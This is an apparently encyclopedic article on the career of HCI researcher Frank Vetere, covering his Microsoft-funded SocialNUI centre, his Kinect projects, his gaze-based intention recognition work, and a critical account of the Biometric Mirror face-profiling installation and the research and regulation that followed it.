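# Frank Vetere: his career and research in human-computer interaction and AI ethics

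## Who is Frank Vetere, and what posts has he held?

Frank Vetere is a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Melbourne, and by mid-2026 he was also its Pro Vice-Chancellor, Global. Much of his research is about how people use technology in everyday life to keep in touch, learn and play, and as they grow old. He led the university's Interaction Design Lab for part of the 2010s, and from 2013 he directed a research centre that Microsoft helped fund. He came to AI ethics chiefly through Biometric Mirror, a 2018 public installation that photographed people and showed them unreliable guesses about their character. He has done nearly all of this work with colleagues and students.

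Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computing systems. It draws on computing, psychology, design and social science, because a well-engineered system can still fail when people try to use it. In a typical project, researchers might build a prototype, put it in a home or a clinic, and watch what people do with it. MPavilion's *Frank Vetere*, a speaker profile from a 2017 events programme, lists his methods as design work, ethnography (close observation of people in their own surroundings), field studies and laboratory experiments. The field is broad, and Melbourne's HCI group works on topics including ageing, digital health, games, robots and people's enjoyment of nature.

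Vetere is now a pro vice-chancellor, a senior executive, at the University of Melbourne. His post belongs to the office of the Deputy Vice-Chancellor for Global, Culture and Engagement. According to his official university profile, *Professor Frank Vetere*, he works on international strategy, which covers partnerships abroad, overseas experience for students, and a more diverse international intake. The university also reported that he hosted the Philippine ambassador, Antonio Albero Morales, to discuss research collaboration and education partnerships. The profile gives no starting date, but he probably took up the post in 2025 or the first half of 2026, because his previous post, as a deputy dean, ended in 2025 and the university's directory listed him in the new one by June 2026.

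### From school teaching to the Interaction Design Lab

Vetere earned a Bachelor of Science at the University of Melbourne and later two graduate diplomas, one from the Melbourne College of Advanced Education and one from Swinburne University of Technology. His entry in the University of Melbourne's directory of researchers, *Prof Frank Vetere*, gives no subject or year for either diploma. Before joining the university's staff, he taught in secondary schools and then worked as a user experience engineer, shaping how products work for the people who use them.

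He completed his doctorate, also at Melbourne, in 2002 with a thesis titled *Redundant Multimedia at the Human-Computer Interface*. In interface design, "redundant" usually means giving the same information in more than one form, as when a program shows a sentence on the screen and also reads it aloud. The University of Melbourne's list of HCI graduates has 31 doctorates between 2002 and 2020, and Vetere's is the earliest. Later theses on the list cover subjects as varied as family mealtimes, treachery in an online game, memorials to the Black Saturday bushfires, and zoo animals. Vetere supervised some of these students, including Joshua Newn, who argued that AI systems working alongside people should be able to read their intentions from where they look. The University of Melbourne's *Past seminars 2019* lists Vetere and Eduardo Velloso as Newn's supervisors.

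The university credits Vetere as a founding member and leader of its HCI group. "Founding member" is probably accurate, since he was not alone. An Interaction Design Group already existed in the 2000s in what was then the Department of Information Systems. SINTEF's *University of Melbourne* (2007), a short description on the Norwegian research institute's site, lists Steve Howard, a senior lecturer, as the group's contact. Vetere was teaching in the department by 2008, when it gave him an award for undergraduate teaching. He received a second award, for postgraduate teaching, in 2009.

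By about 2012, Vetere had become an associate professor, Deputy Head (Research) of the Department of Computing and Information Systems, and leader of the Interaction Design Lab. The source for these posts is TelSoc's *Frank Vetere*, an author page on the Australian telecommunications society's site that accompanies a November 2012 article. The date of his promotion to full professor is less clear. Press coverage from December 2013 calls him "Dr" in one report and "Professor" in others, but Australians often address an associate professor as "Professor", so these titles don't show whether he had been promoted by then.

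He still led the lab in 2017, according to MPavilion. He later gave up the role, probably in 2019, when he became a deputy dean, though this timing is only an inference from the dates. An undated profile on The Conversation lists Wally Smith as a co-leader of the HCI group. Jorge Goncalves and Roisin McNaney lead it now, according to the University of Melbourne's *People* page. The university's *Human-Computer Interaction (HCI) Research Group* page still listed Vetere among the group's researchers in October 2026.

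From 2019 to 2025, Vetere was the deputy dean responsible for engagement in Melbourne's engineering and IT faculty, a job that involved building up the faculty's dealings with industry, government and the public. He kept publishing throughout. A profile from those years, *Prof. Frank Vetere*, on the website of Building 4.0 CRC, a cooperative research centre, lists more than 200 papers, more than $7 million in research funding and seven projects supported by the Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of research outside medicine. By mid-2026 his directory entry listed 256 scholarly works, including recent studies of how people judge the behaviour of AI systems and whom they hold responsible for it.

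Two professional bodies have honoured Vetere for different things. In 2011, he and Cécile Paris shared the CHISIG Medal, awarded by the Computer Human Interaction Special Interest Group (CHISIG), Australia's association for the field. The medal recognises at least ten years of outstanding service to the group and promotion of it, according to *CHISIG Medal*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society of Australia. If the committee followed this rule, his service went back to about 2001, before he had finished his doctorate. CHISIG did not award the medal in the four years after his.

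The second honour, in 2019, was for research. HFESA invited Vetere to give the Ron Cumming Memorial Lecture, an annual honour that comes with a medal and recognises highly esteemed research or application in human factors, the study of how to fit equipment and work to people. Cumming was an aeronautical engineer who in 1956 took charge of a new Human Engineering Group at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories. Large aircraft at the time often touched down short of the runway, and the group's work on that problem led to a landing aid for pilots. Cumming later taught ergonomics to Melbourne students from engineering, architecture, psychology and other subjects. The university's pages misspell his name as "Cummins".

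### The Microsoft centre

For several of the years he ran the lab, Vetere also ran the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces (SocialNUI).

A natural user interface (NUI) is an interface that people control by voice, gesture, gaze, body movement or touch rather than with a keyboard and mouse. It is meant to use abilities that people already have from dealing with the physical world and with each other. The standard example in 2013 was the Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft released in 2010 for its Xbox games console. When a player swings both arms as if holding a golf club, the sensor follows the movement and the ball on the screen rolls towards the hole. In 2011 Microsoft released tools that let outside programmers write software for the Kinect, and they soon took it beyond games. Microsoft Research's *Getting social down under, NUI style* mentions its use for viewing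 medical images during surgery.

The word "social" in the centre's name referred to a gap in NUI research. Most of that research had aimed to improve how one person used one machine, according to the workshop outline *Social NUI*, whereas people mostly talk, play, learn and work with others. Vetere put the point more strongly at the launch, telling CIO Australia for its article *Microsoft Kinect research centre opens in Melbourne* that phones and other devices already had the technology to strengthen social bonds, but nobody was using it for that. He compared the centre's aim with what Facebook had done to graphical user interfaces, which use windows and icons. Presumably he meant that Facebook had turned screens that people used alone, for documents and spreadsheets, into a place to keep up with friends.

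The centre opened on 5 December 2013. Microsoft (2013) announced a budget of A$8 million over three years from the three founding partners, which were Microsoft, the university and the state government of Victoria. The centre was to have 28 dedicated positions, and academics and doctoral students could spend time at Microsoft's laboratories in Cambridge, Beijing and Redmond. The research would cover homes, workplaces, education, health and public spaces. Vetere described the purpose by saying that social NUIs "humanise technology", meaning "making technology work for people rather than people working for technology".

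The staff seems to have grown more slowly than the announcement implied. Sixteen months after the opening, Vetere was advertising for four research fellows, and the team was expected to reach "more than 20 people" over the following three years (International Society for Presence Research, *Four Research Fellows at Microsoft Research Centre in Social Natural User Interfaces*, 2015).

On the day of the launch, a journalist raised with Vetere the concern that Microsoft's money might steer the centre's research towards whatever the company could sell. Vetere dismissed it in The Conversation's *Microsoft partners with university but industry collaboration still weak*. He said an advisory board and the faculty's existing expertise would set the centre's direction. He also pointed to Microsoft's record of publishing research, saying "their focus has always been the contribution of knowledge". He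 acknowledged that Microsoft was a commercial company, which opened up possibilities for commercialisation, and said the centre would explore them where they arose.

His answer deals with only part of the worry. A company that publishes freely is not burying results, but it can still influence which questions researchers ask, and Microsoft had at least one way to do so here. Kenton O'Hara, who directed a team at Microsoft Research, sat on the centre's advisory board, according to *Kenton O'Hara*, a profile on the website of the arts organisation Watershed. Tony Hey, the Microsoft Research vice president who came to Melbourne for the launch, wrote on the company's blog that he expected the centre "to serve as a testing ground" for the company's own NUI technologies. The role Hey described is much closer to product development than anything Vetere said.

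Other evidence suggests that the centre had some independence from Microsoft. O'Hara also held a fellowship at Melbourne, so his ties were not only to the sponsor. Two public bodies helped fund the centre, although neither Microsoft's announcement nor The Conversation's report gives the size of each partner's share. The 2015 job advertisement describes SocialNUI as an autonomous centre within the university department and asks the new fellows for independent research leading to conference papers and journal articles. On balance, Microsoft's influence is clearest in the choice of subject, since the centre studied the kind of interface that the company was then selling. Evidence that the company influenced the findings is lacking. Some of what Vetere and his colleagues did with this technology also had little obvious commercial use. "Kinecting with orangutans", a 2017 paper, is about how zoo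 visitors responded when they saw the apes using it.

Vetere also thought such partnerships were too rare in Australia. An OECD comparison had just ranked the country last of 33 for collaboration between large firms and research institutions. Tim Mazzarol, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Western Australia, blamed the universities, whose reward systems favour journal articles over commercial work. Vetere blamed the economy instead, telling the same reporter that Australia had no Nokia or Ericsson and that the large developers were nearly all foreign, so centres like his were much more common in North America and Europe.

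It is not clear exactly when or why the centre closed. The A$8 million covered an "initial three years" (Dynamic Business, 2013), which would have taken it to the end of 2016. The research fellows' contracts ran until 31 December 2017, and Vetere was still director at some point that year. His official profile says he was director until 2018. (It also says he started in 2004, possibly a mistake for 2014, since the centre only opened in December 2013.) There seems to have been no public announcement of a closure. The dates suggest that the centre closed because its money and contracts ran out and it did not find a second round of funding, though neither Microsoft nor the university appears to have given a reason.

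## What did he study before AI ethics?

Vetere's projects before Biometric Mirror usually combined fieldwork with a prototype, often a working one. Most of the evidence came from interviews and observation, so it tends to be detailed but drawn from few people. Some of this work continued after he turned to AI ethics.

### Staying close while apart

By the early 2000s, couples were using text messages and email to express affection, although neither suited this well. In *Mediating Intimacy*, Vetere, Gibbs and colleagues (2005) studied how couples did this and what a technology made for intimacy might look like. The team included Martin Gibbs and Steve Howard from Melbourne, who wrote several papers with Vetere in this period, and Jesper Kjeldskov from Aalborg University in Denmark.

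Intimacy is hard to study because the acts that matter are private, brief and often trivial to an outsider, so people may forget them before an interviewer asks. The team therefore used cultural probes, packs of materials that people use to record their own lives. Each pack held diaries, scrapbooks, postcards, a digital camera with a printer, and stickers with unfinished sentences such as "I feel alone when …". Participants chose what to record and what to keep to themselves. The researchers suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on this and interviewed each couple four times over seven weeks, partly to ask what the entries meant. Two weeks later, they presented their interpretations to the couples in focus groups.

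Six couples took part. All lived together, had been in a relationship for 4 to 16 years, and used mobile phones and the internet.

The team sorted its findings into what comes before an intimate exchange, what happens during it and what it leaves behind. Trust, commitment and a willingness to disclose things come first. The exchange itself is emotional, with each partner expecting a response, and is often playful, physical or in code ("143" for "I love you"). Afterwards there is "presence-in-absence", a sense of the other person while they are away. The couples worked hard to maintain this sense, but they could also withdraw it. One man, when angry with his wife, put his phone on the mantelpiece to show that he did not wish to "carry" her. Childless couples wanted new ways to play, while working parents mainly wanted time to be a couple again, which suggests that one gadget would not suit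 both.

One of several designs that came out of this was SynchroMate, a round device attached to the palm. Partners had noticed that their messages sometimes crossed, and they took this as a sign of a special connection. SynchroMate would make crossed messages more likely by letting each partner know when the other was composing one, as the "typing" dots in messaging apps do. In *SynchroMate*, Gibbs, Vetere and colleagues (2005) called the device a "phatic" technology, meaning one that, like saying "good morning", keeps up a social connection rather than passing on information.

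SynchroMate was only a design sketch, but the team built Hug Over a Distance, a sleeveless jacket with air channels inside. When a partner sent a hug from a handheld computer, the jacket inflated, pressed lightly on the wearer for four seconds, and sent a kissing sound back to the partner.

The team had not tested any of these designs with couples when it published, but argued that they were valid because they came from observed behaviour. That goes too far, because learning from fieldwork that couples want to feel close while apart doesn't show that an inflatable jacket helps. Vetere and colleagues were more careful about their themes, which they offered as prompts for designers rather than a theory of intimacy. They also acknowledged that they had not considered culture, sexual orientation, class or age. All six couples were white, heterosexual and tertiary-educated.

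### Dancers, orangutans and avatars

At SocialNUI, the Kinect let Vetere and his colleagues build systems that responded to people's whole bodies. Zaher Joukhadar, a software engineer, worked on all three projects described here. Sarah Webber worked on the first two, and Thuong Hoang on the first and third.

The first was Encounters, an installation that the centre and the Victorian College of the Arts created for SummerSalt, an outdoor arts festival in Melbourne in early 2015. Three Kinects hung over an area with three platforms and a large screen. They detected people's presence and movements, including what each person was doing relative to the others, and the system turned this into light and sound. Each visitor had a figure on the screen that changed when they jumped or joined other people. Three dancers wearing sensors mingled with the crowd. The University of Melbourne reported attendance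 of about 1,200 over four Saturday nights.

In Microsoft Research's *Research moves from the lab to the street*, Vetere explained that the centre wanted to know how people explore a public space together and how they "might claim and re-orient" it. The researchers interviewed visitors on the spot, and the system logged what they did.

One result concerned the "honeypot effect", in which people using a public system attract passers-by, who watch, come closer and eventually join in. Earlier research had described these stages. *Uncovering the Honeypot Effect* (2016), which Vetere co-wrote with Wouters, Downs and others, examined what moves people from one stage to the next, what attracts them besides watching others, and what stops the effect from sustaining itself. The team used its observations and the logs to model the paths people take and the influences on them. KU Leuven's *Uncovering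 How People Approach Interactive Installations* describes the model as a way to make designers consider the setting, the space and the other people present.

The model comes from a single installation at an arts festival, where people had come looking for something to do, so it may not apply in a railway station. The dancers were also an attraction themselves, though Webber and other team members reported tensions between the staged performance and the public's participation.

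The second project began at Melbourne Zoo, where orangutans already played on tablets, but only through wire mesh that protected the devices from their strong hands. Sally Sherwen, the zoo's animal welfare specialist, wanted them to play with their whole bodies and whenever they liked. The team kept all the equipment outside the enclosure. A projector shone a game onto the enclosure floor through three panels of bulletproof glass, according to *Kinecting with the orang-utans*, an article in the university's magazine, Pursuit. A Kinect measured depth across the projected area, and Joukhadar's software used the readings to detect touches, so the floor worked like a touchscreen. According to Microsoft's *Kinect brings enrichment to zoo orangutans*, the sensor could stand at any angle if it had a clear view and the far edge of the image was within 4.5 metres.

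All six orangutans tried the system. They touched the moving shapes with their hands, kissed them, swept at them with the backs of their hands, put leaves on them and swung a cloth at them from above. Some rolled across the image. *Orang-utans play video games too, and it can enrich their lives*, the researchers' own account in The Conversation, adds that in the first trial of a game for apes and humans, the orangutans chose to play even with people they had never met. The team hoped to let them choose between games and perhaps one day control their own lighting or temperature. These early observations of six animals, made by the people who built the system, show that the orangutans were interested but not that their welfare improved.

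"Kinecting with Orangutans", a 2017 paper, is about how zoo visitors respond to seeing orangutans play a computer game. Webber wrote it with Marcus Carter, Sherwen, Wally Smith, Joukhadar and Vetere. The team found that visitors responded positively and with empathy, although a zoo might reasonably fear that such a game would make its animals look like a sideshow. The team argued that letting visitors see these games could make them more aware of the animals and make conservation education more effective. The claim about conservation education needs more evidence, since a visitor can warm to an orangutan playing a game and still do nothing for orangutans in the wild.

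In the third project, Vetere, Jenny Waycott and Steven Baker studied whether older people who can't easily leave home could meet in virtual reality (VR). The team recruited 25 people aged 70 or over from Melbourne and rural Victoria and called them the "Technology Explorers". In the first version, a Kinect tracked each person's gestures to move their avatar on a virtual island. Vetere told Pursuit in *How older technology explorers are making waves in VR* (2017) that some older people feared being "left behind" if they didn't engage with technology. He said that taking part in the contemporary world "means having some sort of social presence", and that a core question for the project was how to represent that presence as a body. Participants chose their avatars carefully, and some changed gender or copied a relative. Early feedback was that the design software needed better options for people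 who wanted to look their age.

On the island, the Kinect made tracking errors, and the avatars didn't move or act enough like people, which got in the way of conversation. *Exploring the Design of Social VR Experiences with Older Adults* (Baker, Waycott and colleagues, 2019) reports the workshops that followed, where the researchers asked 22 of the participants what they would prefer. Their ideas included a choir, dancing lessons and a guided tour of Paris, and they wanted someone knowledgeable to lead each activity. The workshops ended with a plan for a place to reminisce, which the team built as School Days, a virtual classroom for up to four people. It used headsets, hand controllers and room sensors instead of the Kinect.

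In *Avatar-Mediated Communication in Social VR*, Baker, Waycott and colleagues (2021) tested School Days over five months, in 26 sessions with 16 people aged 70 to 81 from two groups 150 kilometres apart. Holly, who rarely spoke in groups, found that talking "sort of comes freely" in VR. Participants also shared painful memories, including childhood abuse and, in Yulia's case, the death of her sister in a bombed building. An avatar's limited expressiveness is a handicap in most conversations, but it can sometimes help. Yulia thought personal questions were easier in VR because avatars hid any discomfort on a person's real face.

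Len was not convinced. He preferred meeting in person or, at a distance, using FaceTime, where he could see his granddaughter in Thailand and not "someone who looks like her". Klaus was doubtful at first but came to see "enormous potential" for people who couldn't leave an aged care home.

The participants were hardly neutral. They had joined because technology interested them, they had helped design the system, and two of them were co-authors of the paper. Baker and colleagues saw this involvement as a strength of their method, in which participants share in the research. The method is a good way to find out what older people want from VR, but the study provides weaker evidence on whether VR would relieve isolation for someone alone at home, because Baker, a former social worker, led every session and a researcher sat beside each participant.

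Vetere continued to research shared virtual spaces into 2025 with mixed reality, which places digital objects in a person's view of their real surroundings. The University of Melbourne lists studies from 2023 and 2024 on "volumetric telepresence", which uses three-dimensional images to bring distant people into the same workspace, and studies from 2024 and 2025 on teaching skilled movement.

### Inferring intentions from gaze

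In the project closest to AI research, Ronal Singh, Tim Miller, Joshua Newn, Liz Sonenberg, Eduardo Velloso and Vetere tested whether a computer could infer a person's plans from their gaze. They used Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim train routes between North American cities. Each player holds secret tickets naming pairs of cities to connect, and an opponent who guesses a pair can block the way between them.

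*Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a traveller who has gone from Santa Fe to Denver. The traveller is probably not heading to Oklahoma, because there was a more direct way to get there. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg remain equally plausible. But if the traveller has also been looking at the route from Helena to Seattle, Seattle becomes the best guess.

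The system begins with the eyes. An eye tracker records where the player looks, and software matches each point to a route or card on the screen. A look of at least 60 milliseconds counts as a fixation. For each possible intention, such as claiming a particular route, the system computes a score:

score = log(0.8 × total looking time + 0.2 × number of fixations)

It first multiplies the number of fixations by 60 milliseconds to put the two quantities on a similar scale. The logarithm keeps a route the player has studied for a long time from outweighing a newer interest. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives a probability.

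The second step uses AI planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For each pair of cities, the planner finds efficient ways to connect them, with and without the routes the player has already claimed. The more these plans overlap, the better the goal of connecting those two cities explains the player's moves.

The system then combines the two kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule:

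P(intention | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention | gaze)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The gaze data supply the prior, which is how likely each intention seems before the system considers the moves. The system then lists the ten routes, out of 79, that the player is most likely to want.

The team analysed the gaze of one player from each of 20 pairs. Accuracy was 71% with gaze and 47% with planning alone. Gaze helped more in the harder test, where the system could name only its top route, raising accuracy from 23% to 55%. The paper's results table labels these figures as precision. Recall, the share of a player's claimed routes that the system had predicted, was lower, at 50% with gaze and 34% without it for the top ten routes. With gaze, the system also made earlier predictions in 17 of the 20 games, without extra computation.

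Gaze data made the predictions worse in one game, in which the players kept trying to block each other. The planner did not account for blocking, and the players changed plans so often that their gaze was probably more misleading than informative. The team had also simplified the game in other ways, such as assuming that the player always held wild cards. The same six researchers published a journal version in 2020, and members of the group also designed an agent that told a player during the game what the opponent seemed to intend.

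The 2018 method also assumes that people aren't using their eyes to mislead. The players in the experiment had little reason to try. They knew the researchers were recording their gaze for later analysis, but nobody had told them that their opponents could watch it live as a heatmap.

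## What was Biometric Mirror, and what did it show?

Biometric Mirror opened at the University of Melbourne in July 2018. It guessed at people's traits, including how responsible and how weird they were. In the Ticket to Ride project, the researchers could check their predictions against the routes players later claimed, but nobody could check Biometric Mirror's guesses that way. Its makers knew the guesses were unreliable. They wanted to find out what people thought of the guesses, and of the idea that an employer or the police might act on them.

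Niels Wouters led the project. He held posts in the university's computing school and at Science Gallery Melbourne, according to *Biometric Mirror*, the project's University of Melbourne web page. The gallery commissioned the work, and Vetere's centre, SocialNUI, was its partner. Vetere co-wrote the article that introduced the installation to the public. The 2019 paper *Biometric Mirror*, by Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, describes the system and the field study and lists Vetere last of its eight authors. That place often goes to a senior researcher, but the paper doesn't specify each author's contribution. Reporters mostly quoted Wouters.

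The artist Lucy McRae worked on the exhibition version, which ran at Science Gallery Melbourne from September to November 2018. Walker reports in *Magic mirror* that McRae had met Wouters at a round-table discussion and found his idea frightening. She turned it into a science-fiction beauty salon that offered visitors a "digital facial", an image of their own face reworked towards perfect symmetry. McRae told Walker that everybody came out looking the same, with a pinched nose and a tucked-in chin.

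### The argument for a public debate

Wouters and Vetere gave their reasons in an article published in both The Conversation and Pursuit on 23 July 2018, the day before the installation opened. They began with *Minority Report*, a 2002 film in which police act on three psychics' visions of future murders. The psychics sometimes disagree, and the authorities discard the dissenting reports.

Wouters and Vetere also wrote in the article that companies and governments already hold large collections of linked personal data. Insurers track how their customers drive, and shopping centres analyse faces to choose advertisements. Much of this data goes into "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning outsiders can't see, so it is very hard to know whether a prediction rests on wrong data or a bad assumption. A surveillance camera might mistake a handshake for a drug deal. Wouters and Vetere asked how anyone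 could appeal against such a decision without access to the data or the reasons. They thought accurate data would not be enough, because opacity also makes bias hard to correct.

They proposed two responses. The first was explainable AI, which their colleague Tim Miller was researching and which gives the reasons for a decision in a form anyone can follow. The second was interfaces that showed an AI system's assumptions, so that the public could join a debate about its use. Biometric Mirror was meant to start that debate.

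The point about appeals is good, but the article mostly emphasizes secrecy, and a fully explained decision can still be baseless. If a recruiter tells an applicant that software rejected her because strangers think faces like hers look irresponsible, the explanation doesn't make the decision any better. Biometric Mirror illustrates this problem better than it does openness. Wouters and colleagues later described the installation itself as a black box that gave people few clues about how it worked.

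### From strangers' ratings to a verdict

The system began with the 10k US Adult Faces Database, a public collection of 10,168 photographs assembled by other researchers. For 2,222 of these, the database also included ratings from 1,274 people, who scored the faces from 1 to 10 on traits such as attractiveness and aggressiveness. Each person rated about 26 photographs on average, so each face had roughly 15 raters. The number of photographs each person rated varied so much that a few people probably supplied a large share of the ratings. About 83% of the faces in the database were labelled Caucasian and only 3% Asian.

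Some traits had few images, so the team reduced the ten-point scores to "low", "average" and "high". It then used the rated photographs to train a model with two Microsoft services, Azure Face and Custom Vision. Given a new photograph, the model estimated how the raters would have judged the face. The training data didn't record whether anyone in the pictures was actually responsible or aggressive, so the model could not learn to detect those qualities. In their article, Wouters and Vetere describe the output as an estimate of public perception and warn against drawing conclusions about anyone's psychology.

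A passer-by saw a large screen with live black-and-white video of the space and an invitation to find out what computers knew about them. They consented by raising a hand, which a Kinect detected. After a short briefing and a second request for consent, the system took a single photograph. It displayed its estimate of the person's age and gender, paused for consent again, and then listed 12 more attributes at three-second intervals, each with a confidence value. These included race, kindness, introversion, weirdness and emotional stability.

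The system then selected one of 12 imaginary consequences based on the trait with the highest confidence. People could stop at any point by covering their eyes or walking away, and a closing screen gave instructions for deleting their data.

A reporter tried the system twice for the New Atlas article *Biometric Mirror starkly demonstrates how facial recognition systems amplify human bias*. On the first attempt, the reporter wore glasses, and the system classified them as 50 years old, weird, unhappy, irresponsible and highly aggressive, with 100% confidence in the aggression. Under the team's rule, aggressiveness would have determined the reporter's scenario, which asked people to imagine that their data went to law enforcement, which could then monitor their every movement. On the second attempt, the reporter took off the glasses and smiled more, and the system classified them as 18 years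 younger, of a different ethnicity, kinder and more emotionally stable, but still aggressive.

The 100% figure measures how confidently the model grouped the reporter's face with faces that raters had called highly aggressive, not the probability that the reporter is an aggressive person.

The model wasn't especially good at predicting the ratings either. Wouters and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest, with a different split each time. Precision, the share of the model's labels that matched the raters' labels, was 58.7%. Recall, the share of the raters' labels that the model found, was 53.3%.

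The paper calls most of the predictions "close to random" but gives no baseline for comparison. If the three levels were equally common, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and 58.7% would be well above chance. If most faces were rated "average", a program that always answered "average" might do as well as the model. The paper doesn't give the number of faces at each level or explain how the results for different traits were combined, so readers can't tell how close to random the predictions were.

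The system had two separate faults. Strangers' ratings are poor evidence of character, and the model often failed to reproduce even those ratings. The figures don't fit Wouters's claim to New Atlas that the algorithm "works flawlessly" and only the dataset is wrong. *Can you fix algorithmic bias?*, a text from the museum MOD., likewise calls the algorithm "accurate and correct".

### Fifty days beside a library

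The installation stood for 50 consecutive days in a public space next to one of the university's main libraries. It recorded 798 interactions, of which 653 (about 82%) were completed. People most often left when the system displayed their age, where 77 stopped, compared with 13 at attractiveness. Age came near the start and just before another request for consent, so these figures don't show that people minded a guess about their age more than one about their looks. Three researchers also watched people use the system and interviewed 40 of them for about six minutes each.

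Most people who tried Biometric Mirror enjoyed it, though the team had worried that a low score for attractiveness or a high one for aggressiveness would upset them. They laughed at their own results and their friends', and often took photographs to compare. One described the system as "a computer gone rogue".

Many of the same people could imagine serious consequences. One called losing a job offer for seeming too aggressive "a disturbing future". Another, who worked in welfare, argued that a computer leaves no room for the subtleties that come out when you speak to someone.

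Most interviewees knew of facial analysis only in security and policing, and were comfortable with it there because they thought it made the public safer. They became concerned about profiling only when the interviewers told them, at the end, that shops and recruiters used similar technology. This is reasonable evidence that people knew little about commercial uses, but weaker evidence that the installation itself made them aware, since the researchers supplied some of the information. The team didn't measure anyone's opinions beforehand, so the study can't show how much those opinions changed.

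Most people didn't believe their results, especially when the system got their race wrong. A man with a low score for responsibility pointed out that he had cared for his disabled brother. But several trusted the system. One said the result "must be right" because computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions, and another began to wonder whether they were an introvert after all. Wouters told New Atlas that a surprising number of people reasoned like this, though they are a minority in the paper. A recruiter who trusted computers as much could do a lot of damage.

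The consent gesture also made people think about ordinary surveillance. One interviewee observed that Biometric Mirror asked for permission, whereas people don't really consent to cameras in public. On Twitter, Christine Henry wrote 25 short fictional scenarios in which covering the eyes had become a standard way to refuse consent. In one, people cover their eyes out of habit as they enter a shop.

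Then four companies got in touch. One was an overseas supplier of face recognition that wanted to include Biometric Mirror in its products, and the others were recruitment firms, two local and one overseas. In correspondence with the team, one of the local firms said it wanted to build the algorithm into its hiring process. The researchers did not go ahead with any of the proposals because they knew the algorithm was unreliable. They attributed some of the confusion to overseas news reports that described software for reading personality from a photograph and left out the project's ethical purpose. Four enquiries can't show how common such interest was, but they are evidence that some companies were considering real use of a system built as a warning.

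The publicity was large for a university study. The team counted 155 online news articles in 20 countries and 2,588 social media messages. Science Gallery's *New insights on AI and amazing public and media engagement* repeats a media metrics company's figure of nearly 204 million readers, but this is probably the total audience of the outlets, not the number of people who read about the project. Biometric Mirror later travelled to Science Gallery Dublin, a World Economic Forum meeting in China and museums in the Netherlands.

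### Could it have harmed people?

The obvious objection is that the team misjudged people in order to warn against doing so. It deliberately kept the database's crude labels, which allowed only two genders, and expected the system to get many people wrong. Wouters and colleagues knew of research on the harm such mistakes do, for example to transgender people, and acknowledged that their own study could cause it too.

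The university's ethics committee approved the study, and the team placed contact details for the counselling service beside the screen and online. Each scenario began with "imagine that", so that nobody would think a real decision had followed. During a two-week pilot, two researchers raised ethical concerns, which the team attributed to a lack of public information about the study. In the public version, every screen showed the address of a web page that explained the project.

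Some safeguards were weaker than they looked. The team renamed "emotional instability" as "emotional stability" to make it less hurtful, but a sample scenario in Computerworld still included the line "you also seem very emotionally unstable". The team kept the opening text vague to resemble real surveillance, so many people probably agreed to the photograph without knowing that they would get a score for weirdness. One bystander ended a session by putting her hand in front of the user's face, and the team realised that a bystander could also raise a hand to consent for someone else.

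No user raised a concern through the channels that the team had advertised, but this is only mildly reassuring. The space was open 13 hours a day, about 650 hours in all, and the researchers reported observing it for 51 hours. They didn't contact people afterwards, so they would not have known if a result troubled someone later.

The users had also chosen to take part, on a campus that some of them described as safe. The researchers had expected comments about the two gender labels but received none. They suspected that the installation's resemblance to harmful surveillance had kept away the people whom such surveillance harms most. Serious harm to the typical user seems unlikely, given how much most people enjoyed themselves, but the study provides little evidence about the vulnerable people who most worried the researchers.

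### Rules and research since 2018

In June 2022, Microsoft, whose tools the team had used, announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotion, gender, age and several other attributes, such as hair and makeup. It closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's reasons included the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions" and the risk that customers would use the features to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It made an exception for some accessibility tools. But the announcement dealt with Microsoft's ready-made features and did not mention Custom Vision, which lets customers train a model on their own labelled pictures, so the change alone might not have stopped someone from building another Biometric Mirror.

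The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the bans. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples. Police may not predict criminal behaviour solely from biometric data such as facial features, and a social media platform may not use biometric data to sort people by their assumed sexual orientation. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm CMS notes that a call centre may still track its customers' emotions.

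The imagined scenario in which police monitor people with aggressive faces comes close to what the Act forbids. The hiring scenario is less clear. Responsibility and introversion are neither emotions nor sensitive characteristics like race, so a firm that rejected applicants on these grounds would probably escape the outright bans, though it might still break other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the bans can be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

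Some researchers argue that faces do predict personality. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to estimate five standard personality traits from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimates predicted pay, career advancement and business school rank about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. The researchers warn that firms' growing use of such methods raises concerns about discrimination and individual autonomy.

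These results suggest that something in the photographs is related to people's careers, but it need not be personality. If employers favour people who look conscientious, a score based on looks will predict pay whether or not those people are conscientious. A photograph also reflects choices about clothes, grooming and expression. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) describes a common criticism of research on faces and sensitive traits, that the software often picks up culturally specific ways of presenting oneself rather than biological signals.

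In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that guesses a person's "apparent" personality so that a robot can adapt its first words to them. For about 26% of the people in the test, the system chose the same personality type, out of 16, as human voters did. Like Wouters and Vetere, Chen and colleagues distinguish apparent from actual personality, but they want machines to act on the impression, which Wouters and Vetere used Biometric Mirror to warn against.

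General-purpose chatbots can make similar judgements without special training. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran 13 experiments on four models. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of faces and asked which person was more competent or trustworthy. Its choices reliably followed the facial features that sway human judges, even when the faces belonged to macaques. The pattern held for questions about who was a murderer and whom to hire. Most of these questions forced a choice between two faces, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would offer such a judgement unasked.

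## What has his later research found about explanation and responsibility?

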